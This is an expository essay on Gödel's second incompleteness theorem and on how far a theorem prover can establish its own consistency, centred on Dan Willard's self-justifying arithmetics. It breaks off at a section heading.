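# Can a Theorem Prover Know That It Is Consistent? Partial Self-Verification and Full Self-Justification

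## Consistency, soundness and what a prover can say about itself

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for proofs or checks them, always works in some theory, so Gödel's result limits what the program can establish about that theory. This report is about how much it can still establish.

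The problem predates theorem provers. David Hilbert hoped that mathematicians could prove all of mathematics free of contradiction, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Most logicians think Gödel's theorem ended that hope. Gödel was more cautious at first, and remarked in his 1931 paper that there might be finite proofs that the systems he had studied could not express. Eighty years later, Dan Willard, a logician at the State University of New York at Albany, took up this remark. In *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, a manuscript revised in January 2014, Willard (2013) conjectured that "sophisticated theorem provers are likely to eventually achieve a fragmentary part" of what Hilbert and Gödel had wanted. He accepted that Gödel's theorem rules out the "idealized Utopian" case, in which a system fully establishes that it is consistent. But he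 thought a prover had decent prospects of gaining "fragmentary knowledge" that it is. He estimated that the theorem had settled at least 90 percent of Hilbert's question, and his own work addressed the remainder.

As stated, the conjecture is too vague to prove or refute because it doesn't define "fragmentary" or "knowledge". The related theorems are precise, but they depend on what a sentence about a theory's own consistency states.

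### Turning proofs into numbers

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them, where a computer can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the successor operation (which adds one), addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because there is one case of induction for each formula in the language, but checking whether a sentence is an axiom is still routine (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). The rules of inference are also mechanical, so a computer can always decide whether a finite list of formulas is a proof.

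PA's sentences are about numbers, so Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers to let PA express statements about proofs. Panu Raatikainen's *Gödel Numbering*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through a version of this code. Every symbol gets a number. For example, 0 gets 1, the successor mark ′ gets 2, the equals sign gets 5, and the arrow for "implies" gets 8. A formula's code is the product of successive primes, starting with 2, with the symbol numbers as exponents. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Numbers factor into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 2430.

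In this notation 1 is written 0′, the successor of 0, so the contradiction 0 = 1 is the string 0 = 0′. Its symbol numbers are 1, 5, 1, 2, and its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded the same way, with the codes of its formulas as exponents.

The number 2²⁴³⁰ × 3¹¹⁹⁰⁷⁰ codes a list of two lines, 0 = 0 and then 0 = 1. It does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, even though its last exponent is the code of 0 = 1. The second line is not an axiom, and to get it by modus ponens (from A and "A implies B", infer B) the list would need an earlier line such as 0 = 0 → 0 = 0′. The code of that line has 21 digits, while the only earlier exponent is 2430, which does not code an implication. Every step in this argument is a fact about exponents and primes.

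Gödel discovered that the general version of this check can be expressed in the language of arithmetic. For a theory T there is a formula Prf(x, y), the proof predicate, which holds exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. "The sentence with code y is provable" then becomes "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", and Con(T), the sentence that expresses T's consistency, becomes "there is no x such that Prf(x, 119,070)". Written out in full, Con(T) would be enormous, but it would contain only numbers, addition, multiplication and logical vocabulary.

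If a theory T like PA is consistent, then for each number n, T can prove by calculation that n does not code a proof in T of 0 = 1. But T still cannot prove Con(T), the single sentence stating that no number codes such a proof.

### What Con(T) leaves out

Con(T) also guarantees less than a theorem prover's user might hope. People often confuse four properties here.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, because an inconsistent one would prove 0 = 1, which is false. But a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as in the example below. Consistency and soundness are properties of a theory, which is a mathematical object that exists independently of any software.

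If a prover for PA has a bug that allows an invalid inference, it may print 0 = 1 as a theorem even though PA does not prove it. Fixing the bug makes the program correct, in the sense that it accepts only what the rules of PA allow, but it does not affect whether PA itself is consistent.

The reasoner who uses the program, whether a mathematician or a larger machine, can enter the wrong formula into a flawless prover and so prove the wrong statement. Conversely, a reasoner may rely on an inconsistent theory for decades without trouble if the contradiction takes a very long proof and nobody finds it.

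Gödel's theorem limits the theory a prover uses, but it does not stop the prover from verifying a program, even the one that checks its own proofs. If the theory is unsound, a program that implements it correctly can still output false statements.

### Why the theory cannot prove it

The proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs surprisingly little information about proofs. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves A, and ⊥ for 0 = 1. Then Con(T) is ¬□⊥. Hilbert and Paul Bernays worked out in 1939 what the argument requires, and Martin Löb later tidied it up. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the result as three conditions, usually called the derivability conditions:

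- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A.

PA meets all three. For P1, suppose PA proves A. The proof has some code n, the claim that n codes a proof of A is a calculation, and PA can do calculations. So PA proves that such a number exists. For P2, put a proof of A → B and a proof of A end to end and add B as the last line; PA can show that this always works. P3 amounts to carrying out the argument for P1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of what the textbook calls "tedious tinkering". (P1 is easy to misread. It does not give T the sentence A → □A, which would mean that T proves every truth. It applies only to sentences that T has in fact proved.)

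One more ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that the language can express, it supplies a sentence D such that T proves D equivalent to the claim that D's own code has the property. Apply it to the property of being unprovable in T, and the result is the Gödel sentence G. Now the argument runs:

1. T proves G ↔ ¬□G, by the diagonal lemma.
2. So T proves G → (□G → ⊥), since ¬□G is the same as "□G implies a contradiction".
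3. By P1, T proves □(G → (□G → ⊥)).
4. Using P2 twice, T proves □G → (□□G → □⊥).
5. By P3, T proves □G → □□G.
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves □G → □⊥.
7. Turned around, T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G.

Line 7 is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved inside T: if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. Suppose T also proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥. Then it would prove ¬□G by line 7, G by line 1, and □G by P1. So if T proves Con(T), it proves both ¬□G and □G, and is therefore inconsistent.

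PA is strong enough to formalize this argument, so it proves the sentence "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA)". A prover working in PA can therefore prove its own limitation, but only on the assumption that PA is consistent.

The conditions matter because there are other ways to write "T is consistent", and some of them are provable in T. J. Barkley Rosser devised one in 1936 for a different purpose. Say that a sentence is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. It has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k, so any Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code no larger than k, and PA can check those finitely many numbers one by one. This "consistency proof" is worth very little, because it checks only for contradictions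 with small codes and rules out the rest by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how a formula expresses provability and not just on which sentences it picks out. Anyone who claims that a system proves its own consistency therefore needs to specify which sentence it proves.

### If I prove it, is it true?

Before it finds a proof of A, a prover might try to establish that if it ever proves A, then A is true. This statement, written □A → A, is the simplest kind of reflection principle, and it looks weaker than consistency.

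According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable, unlike G, which asserts its own unprovability. Three years later, Löb showed that they are by proving a much more general result. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □A → A, and add ¬A to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□A, the statement that T does not prove A. It can also prove that if T does not prove A, then adding ¬A to T creates no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent, which means that T already proved A.

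Conversely, the second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥ (0 = 1), because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing Con(T).

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement of combinatorics. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore cannot prove "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem is true" either. Nearly every mathematician thinks PA is sound, in which case every sentence of the form □A → A is true. But PA proves only the useless ones, where it already proves A. The prover can check a particular proof of A and conclude A, but it cannot prove in advance that every proof it might find has a true conclusion.

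### A consistent theory that is wrong about itself

Besides failing to prove something true about itself, a consistent theory can also prove something false about itself. An example is the theory U, which is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, so is U, because a contradiction in U would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second theorem rules out. Yet U proves its own inconsistency, as Yan Sheng explains on a mathematics blog. PA can prove that any proof in PA is also a proof in U, so it proves that if PA is inconsistent, then U is too. U has "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, so it proves ¬Con(U).

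U is therefore consistent but unsound, and one of its false theorems is that U is inconsistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calls it a "self-hating theory". An Oxford University Press blog post (2016) points out a perverse consequence: adding the true claim that such a theory is consistent makes it inconsistent, while adding the false claim that it is inconsistent leaves it consistent.

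A theory can prove that a proof of 0 = 1 exists when there is none, because an existence proof does not have to give an example. U proves "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in U", but for each particular number, U also proves that this number does not. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of those cases. U is true of certain structures, called non-standard models, that contain all the ordinary numbers and additional elements. In those structures, the "code" of the contradiction is one of the additional elements, so it does not correspond to any proof that someone could write down.

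A prover working in U would make no formal mistakes, but a reasoner who believed U's theorem about itself would reject a consistent theory. So consistency is not enough to make a theory's theorems about itself trustworthy.

### Which theorems consistency does protect

If a consistent theory can do basic calculation, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number x has property P", where a bounded computation can check P for any given x. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence. If a Π1 sentence is false, some particular number is a counterexample, and the theory can prove that by calculation. If the theory also proved the sentence, it would be inconsistent.

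This argument does not apply to ¬Con(PA), which has the opposite form, "some number x has property P", called Σ1. Refuting a false sentence of that form by calculation would mean checking every number. A consistent theory can therefore wrongly prove that a theory is inconsistent, as U does, but not that one is consistent.

Π2 sentences are one level up and have the form "for every x there is a y such that P". The statement that a function is total, meaning it has a value for every input, typically has this form.

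### Proofs with and without lemmas

Con(T) also depends on which way of writing proofs we choose. This choice is harmless for PA but decisive for weak theories.

A Hilbert-style proof is a list of lines like the one coded above. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as modus ponens. Mathematicians work in roughly the same way, proving a lemma once and then using it whenever they need it.

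A semantic tableau proves a sentence by showing that its negation contradicts the axioms. It breaks the negation and the axioms into parts, splitting into branches wherever there are alternatives. Suppose A and A → B are axioms and the goal is B. The tableau starts with A, A → B and ¬B. The implication splits it into two branches, one with ¬A and the other with B. The first branch contradicts A and the second contradicts ¬B, so both close, and the closed tree is the proof.

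A tableau cannot bring in a lemma from outside. Everything in the tree comes from taking apart the axioms and the negated goal. If one tableau proves L and another proves L → M, no rule combines them into a proof of M, so the prover has to build a new tree for M from the beginning. Adding the cut rule, of which modus ponens is one form, would let the prover use any sentence it has already proved.

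Dropping the cut rule loses no theorems, because any proof can be rewritten without it by a general method called cut elimination. But the rewritten proof can be longer by a tower of exponentials. PA can prove that the method always works, so it can also prove that "no Hilbert-style proof of 0 = 1" and "no tableau proof of 0 = 1" are equivalent. A theory too weak to prove that numbers that large exist may be able to prove the tableau version but not the Hilbert-style one.

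Willard, whose own arithmetics include an axiom stating that they are consistent, also uses a method between the two, which he calls Tab-k. A Tab-k proof is a chain of tableaux in which each result can serve as an axiom for later ones if it is no more complex than a Πk or Σk sentence. Tab-1 allows Π1 and Σ1 lemmas. Tab-2 also allows Π2 lemmas, including statements that some fast-growing function has a value for every input.

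## What full self-justification would require, and why it fails

Willard calls a set of axioms self-justifying under a given proof method if the axioms are consistent and one of their theorems states that the method never derives a contradiction from them. The definition specifies the proof method because a theory may be able to prove that 0 = 1 has no tableau proof, yet be unable to prove that it has no Hilbert-style proof.

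Willard requires a self-justifying theory both to prove its own consistency and to be consistent, because a theory can meet either condition without the other. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false one that it is consistent. The theory does not have to show that its consistency statement is true, but a mathematician has to do so from outside the theory.

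The definition sets no minimum for the arithmetic or the proof method, so a very weak system can meet it. Full self-justification is a much stronger ideal, in which a system with ordinary arithmetic proves, by its own unrestricted means, one general statement that it is consistent or sound. In partial self-verification, a system proves a restricted version of that statement.

### An axiom that covers itself

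We can easily make a theory state its own consistency by adding the statement as an axiom. Adding Con(PA) to PA is not quite enough, because Con(PA) covers only PA and not the enlarged theory that includes Con(PA) as an axiom. The new axiom has to cover itself too, so Willard uses a sentence of this form: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the original axioms together with this sentence."

The diagonal lemma justifies the words "this sentence" in the axiom. It gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence with S's code number can be added to PA without creating a proof of 0 = 1. Stephen Kleene worked out how to write such sentences in 1938. He warned that a theory with such an axiom may still be inconsistent, and Hartley Rogers and Robert Jeroslow later repeated the warning. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness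 Theorem*, describes the axiom as relatively easy to encode but "potentially devastating".

With PA, the result is always a contradiction. Let T be PA plus S.

1. T proves S, because S is one of its axioms. S is provably equivalent to Con(T), so T proves Con(T).
2. T contains PA, and a computer can still recognize its axioms, so T meets the derivability conditions P1 to P3. By the second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).
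3. Therefore T is inconsistent.

PA plus S is inconsistent, so S is false, because S states that PA plus S is consistent. This is not evidence against PA. PA itself proves ¬S, which also follows from Löb's theorem. Deriving a contradiction from PA plus S amounts to proving ¬S in PA, so S is equivalent to "PA does not prove ¬S", and ¬S is equivalent to "PA proves ¬S". ¬S is therefore a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability, and Löb showed that PA proves all such sentences.

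If PA is sound, then Con(PA) is true, so PA plus Con(PA) is sound too. This larger theory proves that PA is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. We can add its consistency statement as a further axiom and repeat the process, and each new theory proves the consistency of the one before it but not its own.

Willard's theories contain an axiom like S, but they avoid the contradiction because their arithmetic is too weak, or their proof method too restricted, to carry out step 2.

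### Consistency, Π1 soundness and full soundness

A user might want a prover to establish not just that it is consistent, but that all its Π1 theorems are true or, better still, that all its theorems are true.

By the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. Any consistent theory that can do basic calculation is also Π1 sound, even though Π1 soundness looks like a stronger property. PA can formalize the argument for this, so it proves that its consistency and its Π1 soundness are equivalent, and it can prove neither.

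A more direct argument, using only the first incompleteness theorem, also shows that a consistent T cannot prove its own Π1 soundness. The Gödel sentence G is a Π1 sentence, and T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T also proved □G → G, the statement that if G is provable then it is true. Then G would follow from either □G or ¬□G, so T would prove G, which a consistent T never does. In a 1972 note, Gödel called a version of this result the "best and most general version" of the unprovability of consistency. It is so general because its proof relies only on P1, not P2 or P3.

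T cannot even state its full soundness, the claim that everything it proves is true, in one sentence. That would require a formula True(x) for which T proves True(A) ↔ A for every sentence A. Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has such a formula. If a theory had one, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(L). Since L would also be equivalent to True(L), the theory would be inconsistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the closest T can get is an infinite list of sentences □A → A, one for each A. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only when it already proves A.

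The difference between consistency and soundness has practical consequences. For example, the "self-hating" theory U proves that a program searching PA for a proof of 0 = 1 will eventually find one and halt. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, so a prover based on U would give some wrong answers about which programs halt.

### What Gödel left open in 1931

Gödel was pursuing Hilbert's goal of a consistency proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, when he found the incompleteness theorems (Zach 2006). He announced the second theorem in an abstract in October 1930. According to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), it rules out any consistency proof for systems like *Principia Mathematica* or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory by methods that can be formulated in those systems.

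Hilbert wanted a consistency proof by finite means. The theorem rules one out only if the system can express every finite proof, which Gödel declined to assume in 1931. He wrote that Hilbert's standpoint requires only that a finite proof exist, and that "there might conceivably be finite proofs which cannot be stated in P", where P is the formal system of his paper.

Willard takes the remark as a sign that a diluted form of Hilbert's programme could succeed, and he has some biographical evidence that Gödel was sympathetic to the idea. According to Palle Yourgrau's biography, John von Neumann had to "argue against Gödel himself" in the early 1930s about whether the programme was finished. The logician Gerald Sacks recalled Gödel telling him that the theorem left the programme "very much alive". Anil Nerode, also a logician, told Willard that Stanley Tennenbaum had similar conversations with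 Gödel.

There are good reasons to doubt this reading. Gödel imagined proving the consistency of P by methods that P cannot express, whereas Willard's theories are weak and each one states its own consistency. Gödel also seems to have changed his mind. Willard himself mentions a 1933 lecture in which Gödel hinted that the theorem was more significant, and notes that Gödel came to regard it as fully general after Alan Turing's analysis of computation.

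The recollections are second-hand or third-hand, and they fit another kind of revival of Hilbert's programme at least as well. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by assuming a principle that PA cannot prove, a form of induction that runs beyond the natural numbers up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. Gödel's own consistency proof, published in 1958, also goes beyond PA's methods. If he thought that Hilbert's programme was alive, he may well have meant that mathematicians should look for stronger methods that they could still trust. Willard's theorems are correct whatever Gödel meant, but the 1931 remark gives little support to Willard's conjecture about theorem provers.

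### Consistency statements that PA can prove

Rosser's definition of provability is one of several that let PA prove sentences that look very much like statements of its own consistency.

The crudest example is due to Andrzej Mostowski. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, describes it along with several subtler ones. A sentence is M-provable if it has a proof that is not a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the M-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones, because PA has no proof of 0 = 1. PA proves immediately that 0 = 1 is not M-provable, but it would prove the same about a theory that had 0 = 1 as an axiom.

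Mostowski's predicate satisfies P1 and P3 but not P2, the condition that corresponds to modus ponens. In an inconsistent theory, the sentences 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 → 0 = 1 would both be M-provable, but 0 = 1 would not be. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove P2 for this predicate.

PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable, so no version of Rosser's predicate can satisfy both P2 and P3. Kurahashi cites versions that satisfy only P2, only P3, or neither. The versions differ in how they code proofs, and therefore in how they order them.

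With these predicates, it also matters how we define consistency. We could say that 0 = 1 is unprovable, or that no sentence is provable together with its negation. For the standard predicate, PA proves that these are equivalent. But Kurahashi constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy Hilbert and Bernays's original conditions of 1939, and for these PA proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable but does not prove that no sentence is provable together with its negation. Gödel instead used the statement that at least one formula is unprovable. According to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), neither Hilbert and Bernays's conditions nor Löb's are enough to make that statement unprovable.

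Solomon Feferman's 1960 example keeps the rules of proof but changes the description of the axioms. The new description lists PA's axioms as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and admits each one only if it is consistent with all the ones before it. If PA is consistent, every axiom is admitted, so the description picks out exactly the axioms of PA.

PA can prove that the admitted axioms are consistent. A proof of a contradiction from them would use only finitely many, and one of these, say Aₙ, would come last in the list. But Aₙ was admitted only because A₁ to Aₙ are consistent, so no such proof exists.

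This predicate satisfies P1 and P2, so unlike Mostowski's it respects modus ponens. It fails P3 because confirming that Aₙ belongs on the list requires knowing that no contradiction can be proved from A₁, …, Aₙ, and no finite calculation can establish that in general. Feferman also proved that redescribing the axioms cannot give such a result without this problem. If a Σ1 formula describes them, so that a finite calculation can confirm that something is an axiom, then PA cannot prove the resulting consistency statement.

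All these predicates agree with ordinary provability if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that they agree, because it would then also prove Con(PA). The predicates also do not help with soundness. Each satisfies P1, so the argument about G still applies, and for each there is a sentence for which PA cannot prove "if this is provable in the new sense, then it is true".

### Detlefsen's case for more cautious proofs

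Most logicians treat these examples as tricks that show how carefully one must state the second theorem, but the philosopher Michael Detlefsen took some of them more seriously. In *On an Alleged Refutation of Hilbert's Program Using Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem* (1990), he calls systems like Rosser's and Feferman's "consistency-minded" because they build a consistency check into the definition of a proof, and he argues that Hilbert could have used them.

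Detlefsen's argument depends on what Hilbert wanted from formal mathematics. He reads Hilbert as dividing mathematics into a "real" part, whose statements have a concrete meaning that finite reasoning can handle, and an "ideal" part, only an instrument for deriving real statements more efficiently. An instrument has to be safe and useful, but it doesn't have to match the way mathematicians normally define a proof. So if a consistency-minded system has the same theorems as PA, and finite reasoning can show that it is safe, Hilbert should be willing to use it instead.

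The obvious difficulty is that finite reasoning cannot show that the two systems have the same theorems. Detlefsen replies that it doesn't need to. Hilbert needed a finite proof that his instrument would never give a false answer to a question that finite reasoning could settle, but he needed only convincing evidence that it would give enough answers. Detlefsen regarded it as an open question whether this rescues Hilbert's programme. Chow (2020), in *Michael Detlefsen*, reports that Detlefsen still thought in 2019 that the second theorem had not defeated the programme, and Chow partly agreed.

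In *How to Say Things with Formalisms*, Auerbach replied with a story about three people. Edna uses the standard definition of a proof and does not believe that PA is consistent, because her beliefs are just the theorems of PA. Ralph uses a consistency-minded definition and says he does believe that PA is consistent. Leopold worries that PA might be inconsistent. When he asks Ralph what he means, Ralph turns out to believe only that the largest consistent part of PA is consistent, which Leopold never doubted.

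Auerbach then describes how Ralph would work with Feferman's version. Ralph generates ordinary proofs. Whenever one ends in a contradiction, he finds the last axiom it uses and throws out every proof that relies on that axiom or a later one. What remains is secure, but Ralph doesn't know how much of PA it includes. Auerbach grants that an instrumentalist may prefer a secure system of unknown extent. But he objects that we care about Ralph's system only to the extent that we believe it coincides with PA, and believing that means believing PA is consistent. The more confident we are of this, the less reason we have to bother with Ralph's system.

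I find Auerbach's reply convincing for theorem provers. A Rosser-style prover could keep a log of everything it derives and reject any sentence whose negation is already there. This check is easy to run and resembles the way mathematicians compare new results with what they already know. But the log could still contain A, A → B and ¬B, which cannot all be true even though none of them is the negation of another.

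Feferman's version avoids this problem, since its theorems are closed under modus ponens. But, as Detlefsen points out, it is not effective, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of axioms is consistent. A prover that followed Ralph's procedure could accept theorems only provisionally, since it might have to withdraw them later.

### Ways to ask for less

The consistency-minded systems change what "consistent" means. A more promising approach is to keep the ordinary meaning and give up some other part of the ideal. There are five main ways to do this:

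- Assume less arithmetic. Some of Willard's theories, for example, do not prove that any two numbers have a product.
- Restrict the proof rules. A theory might prove that 0 = 1 has no tableau proof and leave open whether it has a Hilbert-style one.
- Replace the single statement with a series. PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Willard contrasts his own results, in which one axiom states consistency, with those of the logician Sergei Artemov, in which an infinite series of theorems takes its place.
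- Verify only a part of the system, such as a finite set of its axioms or the program that checks its proofs.
- Replace proof with probability, so that a reasoner gives a high probability to its own reliability without proving it.

Whichever of these a system uses, we can test the result by asking whether an inconsistent system could have produced the same certificate.

A proof of Con(T) in T fails this test, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. So even if a consistent PA could prove Con(PA), the proof alone would not reassure anyone who doubted PA. By Gödel's theorem it cannot, so if a prover correctly derived Con(PA) from the axioms of PA, we would have to conclude that PA is inconsistent.

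Willard's axiom does not provide full self-justification either, because PA plus S contains an axiom of the same kind and is inconsistent. The reason to believe his axiom is his separate proof that the theories containing it are consistent. A procedure that produces a proof for every number in Artemov's series also fails to provide full self-justification. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) includes a case for numbers that do code a proof of 0 = 1, in which the procedure derives the required sentence from the contradiction.

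A proof of T's consistency in a different theory can be evidence that T is consistent. Suppose a theory B can do basic calculations and proves Con(T). If B is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, including Con(T), so T is consistent. But a consistent T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T), so B has to assume something that T does not, and anyone who relies on the proof has to trust that assumption.

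## Willard's arithmetic with an axiom that says it is consistent

Willard's conjecture about theorem provers rests mainly on a family of theories that he calls IS_D(A), where IS stands for "Introspective Semantics". The user chooses a theory A, such as PA, and a proof method D. IS_D(A) then proves every Π1 theorem of A, and one of its axioms is that IS_D(A) itself is consistent under D. This version comes from Willard (2005), *An exploration of the partial respects in which an axiom system*, and improves on a system he published in 1993.

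PA becomes inconsistent if we add an axiom saying that the resulting theory is consistent. Willard therefore had to weaken arithmetic enough to avoid the contradiction while keeping as many useful theorems as he could, and he started with the language.

### Division without multiplication

The language of IS_D(A) has eight functions. Six of them never return a number larger than their largest input: subtraction, division, maximum, logarithm, root, and a function that counts the 1s among the last few binary digits. Subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and division rounds down, so 11 ÷ 3 = 3. The other two, addition and doubling, can produce larger numbers. Doubling could be written as x + x, but having a separate function for it keeps the names of large numbers short. The number 12 is Double(Double(Double(1) + 1)).

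There is no symbol for multiplication. Instead, Willard defines a three-place relation Mult(x, y, z), which holds when x times y is z:

- If x or y is 0, then z = 0.
- Otherwise, z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y.

For example, Mult(3, 4, 12) holds because 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and 11 ÷ 3, rounded down, is 3, which is less than 4. Dividing 13 or 14 by 3 and rounding down also gives 4, but both fail the second test because the number just before each one gives 4 too.

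IS_D(A) can prove every correct multiplication of particular numbers, and it can also state general laws. For example, the sentence "for all x, y and z, Mult(x, y, z) holds exactly when Mult(y, x, z) does" expresses that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This is a Π1 sentence, and every Π1 sentence of ordinary arithmetic has a counterpart in Willard's language that is true exactly when the original is.

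The theory lacks the statement that any two numbers have a product, which is the Π2 sentence "for every x and y there is a z such that Mult(x, y, z)". The corresponding statement about addition can take a Π1 form, because the language has a term, x + y, that bounds the sum z. No term in the language grows fast enough to bound a product in the same way.

### Four groups of axioms

Willard divides the axioms into four groups, numbered 0 to 3. Group-0 defines 0, 1, addition and doubling. Group-1 is a finite set of Π1 sentences from which the theory can prove any true sentence that a bounded computation can check, such as 12 ÷ 3 = 4. A bounded computation can also check whether the number p codes a proof of Φ in PA.

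Group-2 imports the Π1 theorems of A. It has one axiom for each Π1 sentence Φ:

"For every p, if p codes a Hilbert-style proof of Φ in A, then Φ."

Suppose A is PA and Φ is the law that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. PA proves Φ by induction, and the proof has some code p. IS_D(PA) has no induction axioms and might not be able to find such a proof, but it can check that p codes one. The Group-2 axiom for Φ then gives Φ, so the weak theory gets PA's results without being able to carry out PA's inductive reasoning.

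Willard uses axioms of the form "if A proves Φ, then Φ" instead of listing the Π1 theorems of A as axioms. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard 2001) explains that he does this because no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of PA, so a computer could not recognize the axioms on such a list. A computer can easily check whether a sentence has the conditional form.

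Let A be PA and let Φ be 0 = 1, a trivial Π1 sentence. The conditional axiom becomes "if any number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, then 0 = 1". Since 0 ≠ 1, no number codes such a proof. So IS_D(PA) proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, without using its own consistency axiom.

This is not a discovery about PA, because Group-2 amounts to assuming that PA's Π1 theorems are true, and PA itself proves that this assumption is equivalent to Con(PA). If PA were inconsistent, IS_D(PA) would have the same axioms and would still prove that PA is consistent. But some number would code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and IS_D(PA) would use that number to derive 0 = 1.

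Group-3 is a single axiom stating that method D never proves both a Π1 sentence and its negation from Groups 0, 1 and 2 together with this axiom itself. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, shows how to write it. The construction starts with a formula Γ(g), which has a blank g for a number. Γ(g) states that no such pair of proofs exists from Groups 0 to 2 plus one extra sentence, which is obtained by putting the number g into the blank of the formula whose code is g. If n is the code of Γ, the extra sentence described by Γ(n) is Γ(n) itself, so Γ(n) is the Group-3 axiom.

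The axiom is itself a Π1 sentence:

∀x ∀y ∀p ∀q ¬[Pair(x, y) ∧ Prf(x, p) ∧ Prf(y, q)]

Pair(x, y) means that x codes a Π1 sentence and y codes its negation, and Prf(x, p) means that p codes a proof in IS_D(A) of the sentence that x codes.

Willard concedes that the axiom gives the theory "essentially a 1-line proof" of its consistency, which he compares to an "instinctive faith". A sceptic will object that the theory has only assumed what it was supposed to prove. Willard makes consistency an axiom because a tableau proof can start only from axioms and the negated goal, so later tableaux could not use a consistency statement that was only a theorem. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, calls Willard's theories "not completely natural" because they have axioms built with the diagonal lemma. Pakhomov's own theory, which is also very weak, proves its consistency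 from axioms about sets.

### Which contradictions the axiom excludes

How much the Group-3 axiom states depends on the proof method D. Willard allows two.

One is the semantic tableau, the tree that refutes the negation of the theorem. It needs two further rules for sentences about all numbers or some number. From "every v has property P", we may infer that t has P for any term t, such as 1 + 1. From "some v has P", we may introduce a new name u and infer that u has P.

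The other method is Tab-1, the chain of tableaux that can reuse Π1 and Σ1 results as lemmas. If one tableau proves a Π1 sentence L and another proves that L implies M, a third can take both as axioms and prove M, provided that "L implies M" is itself Π1 or Σ1. Tab-1 therefore has a limited form of modus ponens.

Willard calls a theory Level-1 consistent under a given proof method if the theory can't prove both a Π1 sentence and its negation by that method. The Group-3 axiom states that IS_D(A) is Level-1 consistent. His 1993 system had a weaker axiom, stating only that there is no tableau proof of 0 = 1.

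In PA the two statements are equivalent, because if a sentence and its negation both have proofs, joining the proofs end to end and adding a few lines gives a proof of 0 = 1. A plain tableau has no rule for combining the two proofs. Tab-1 does, but the size of the joined proof's code is then a problem. In a binary code, joining two proofs adds their lengths, so the code of the joined proof is about as large as the product of the two original codes. A theory that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product may be unable to prove that the joined proof exists. It could therefore prove that there is no proof of 0 = 1 without settling whether some Π1 sentence and its negation both have proofs.

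The 2005 axiom closes this gap for Π1 sentences, which include many of the interesting statements of number theory. Willard says the change matters because no algorithm separates the true Π1 sentences from the false ones, whereas calculation can settle whether an equation like 0 = 1 is true.

### Why the axiom is true

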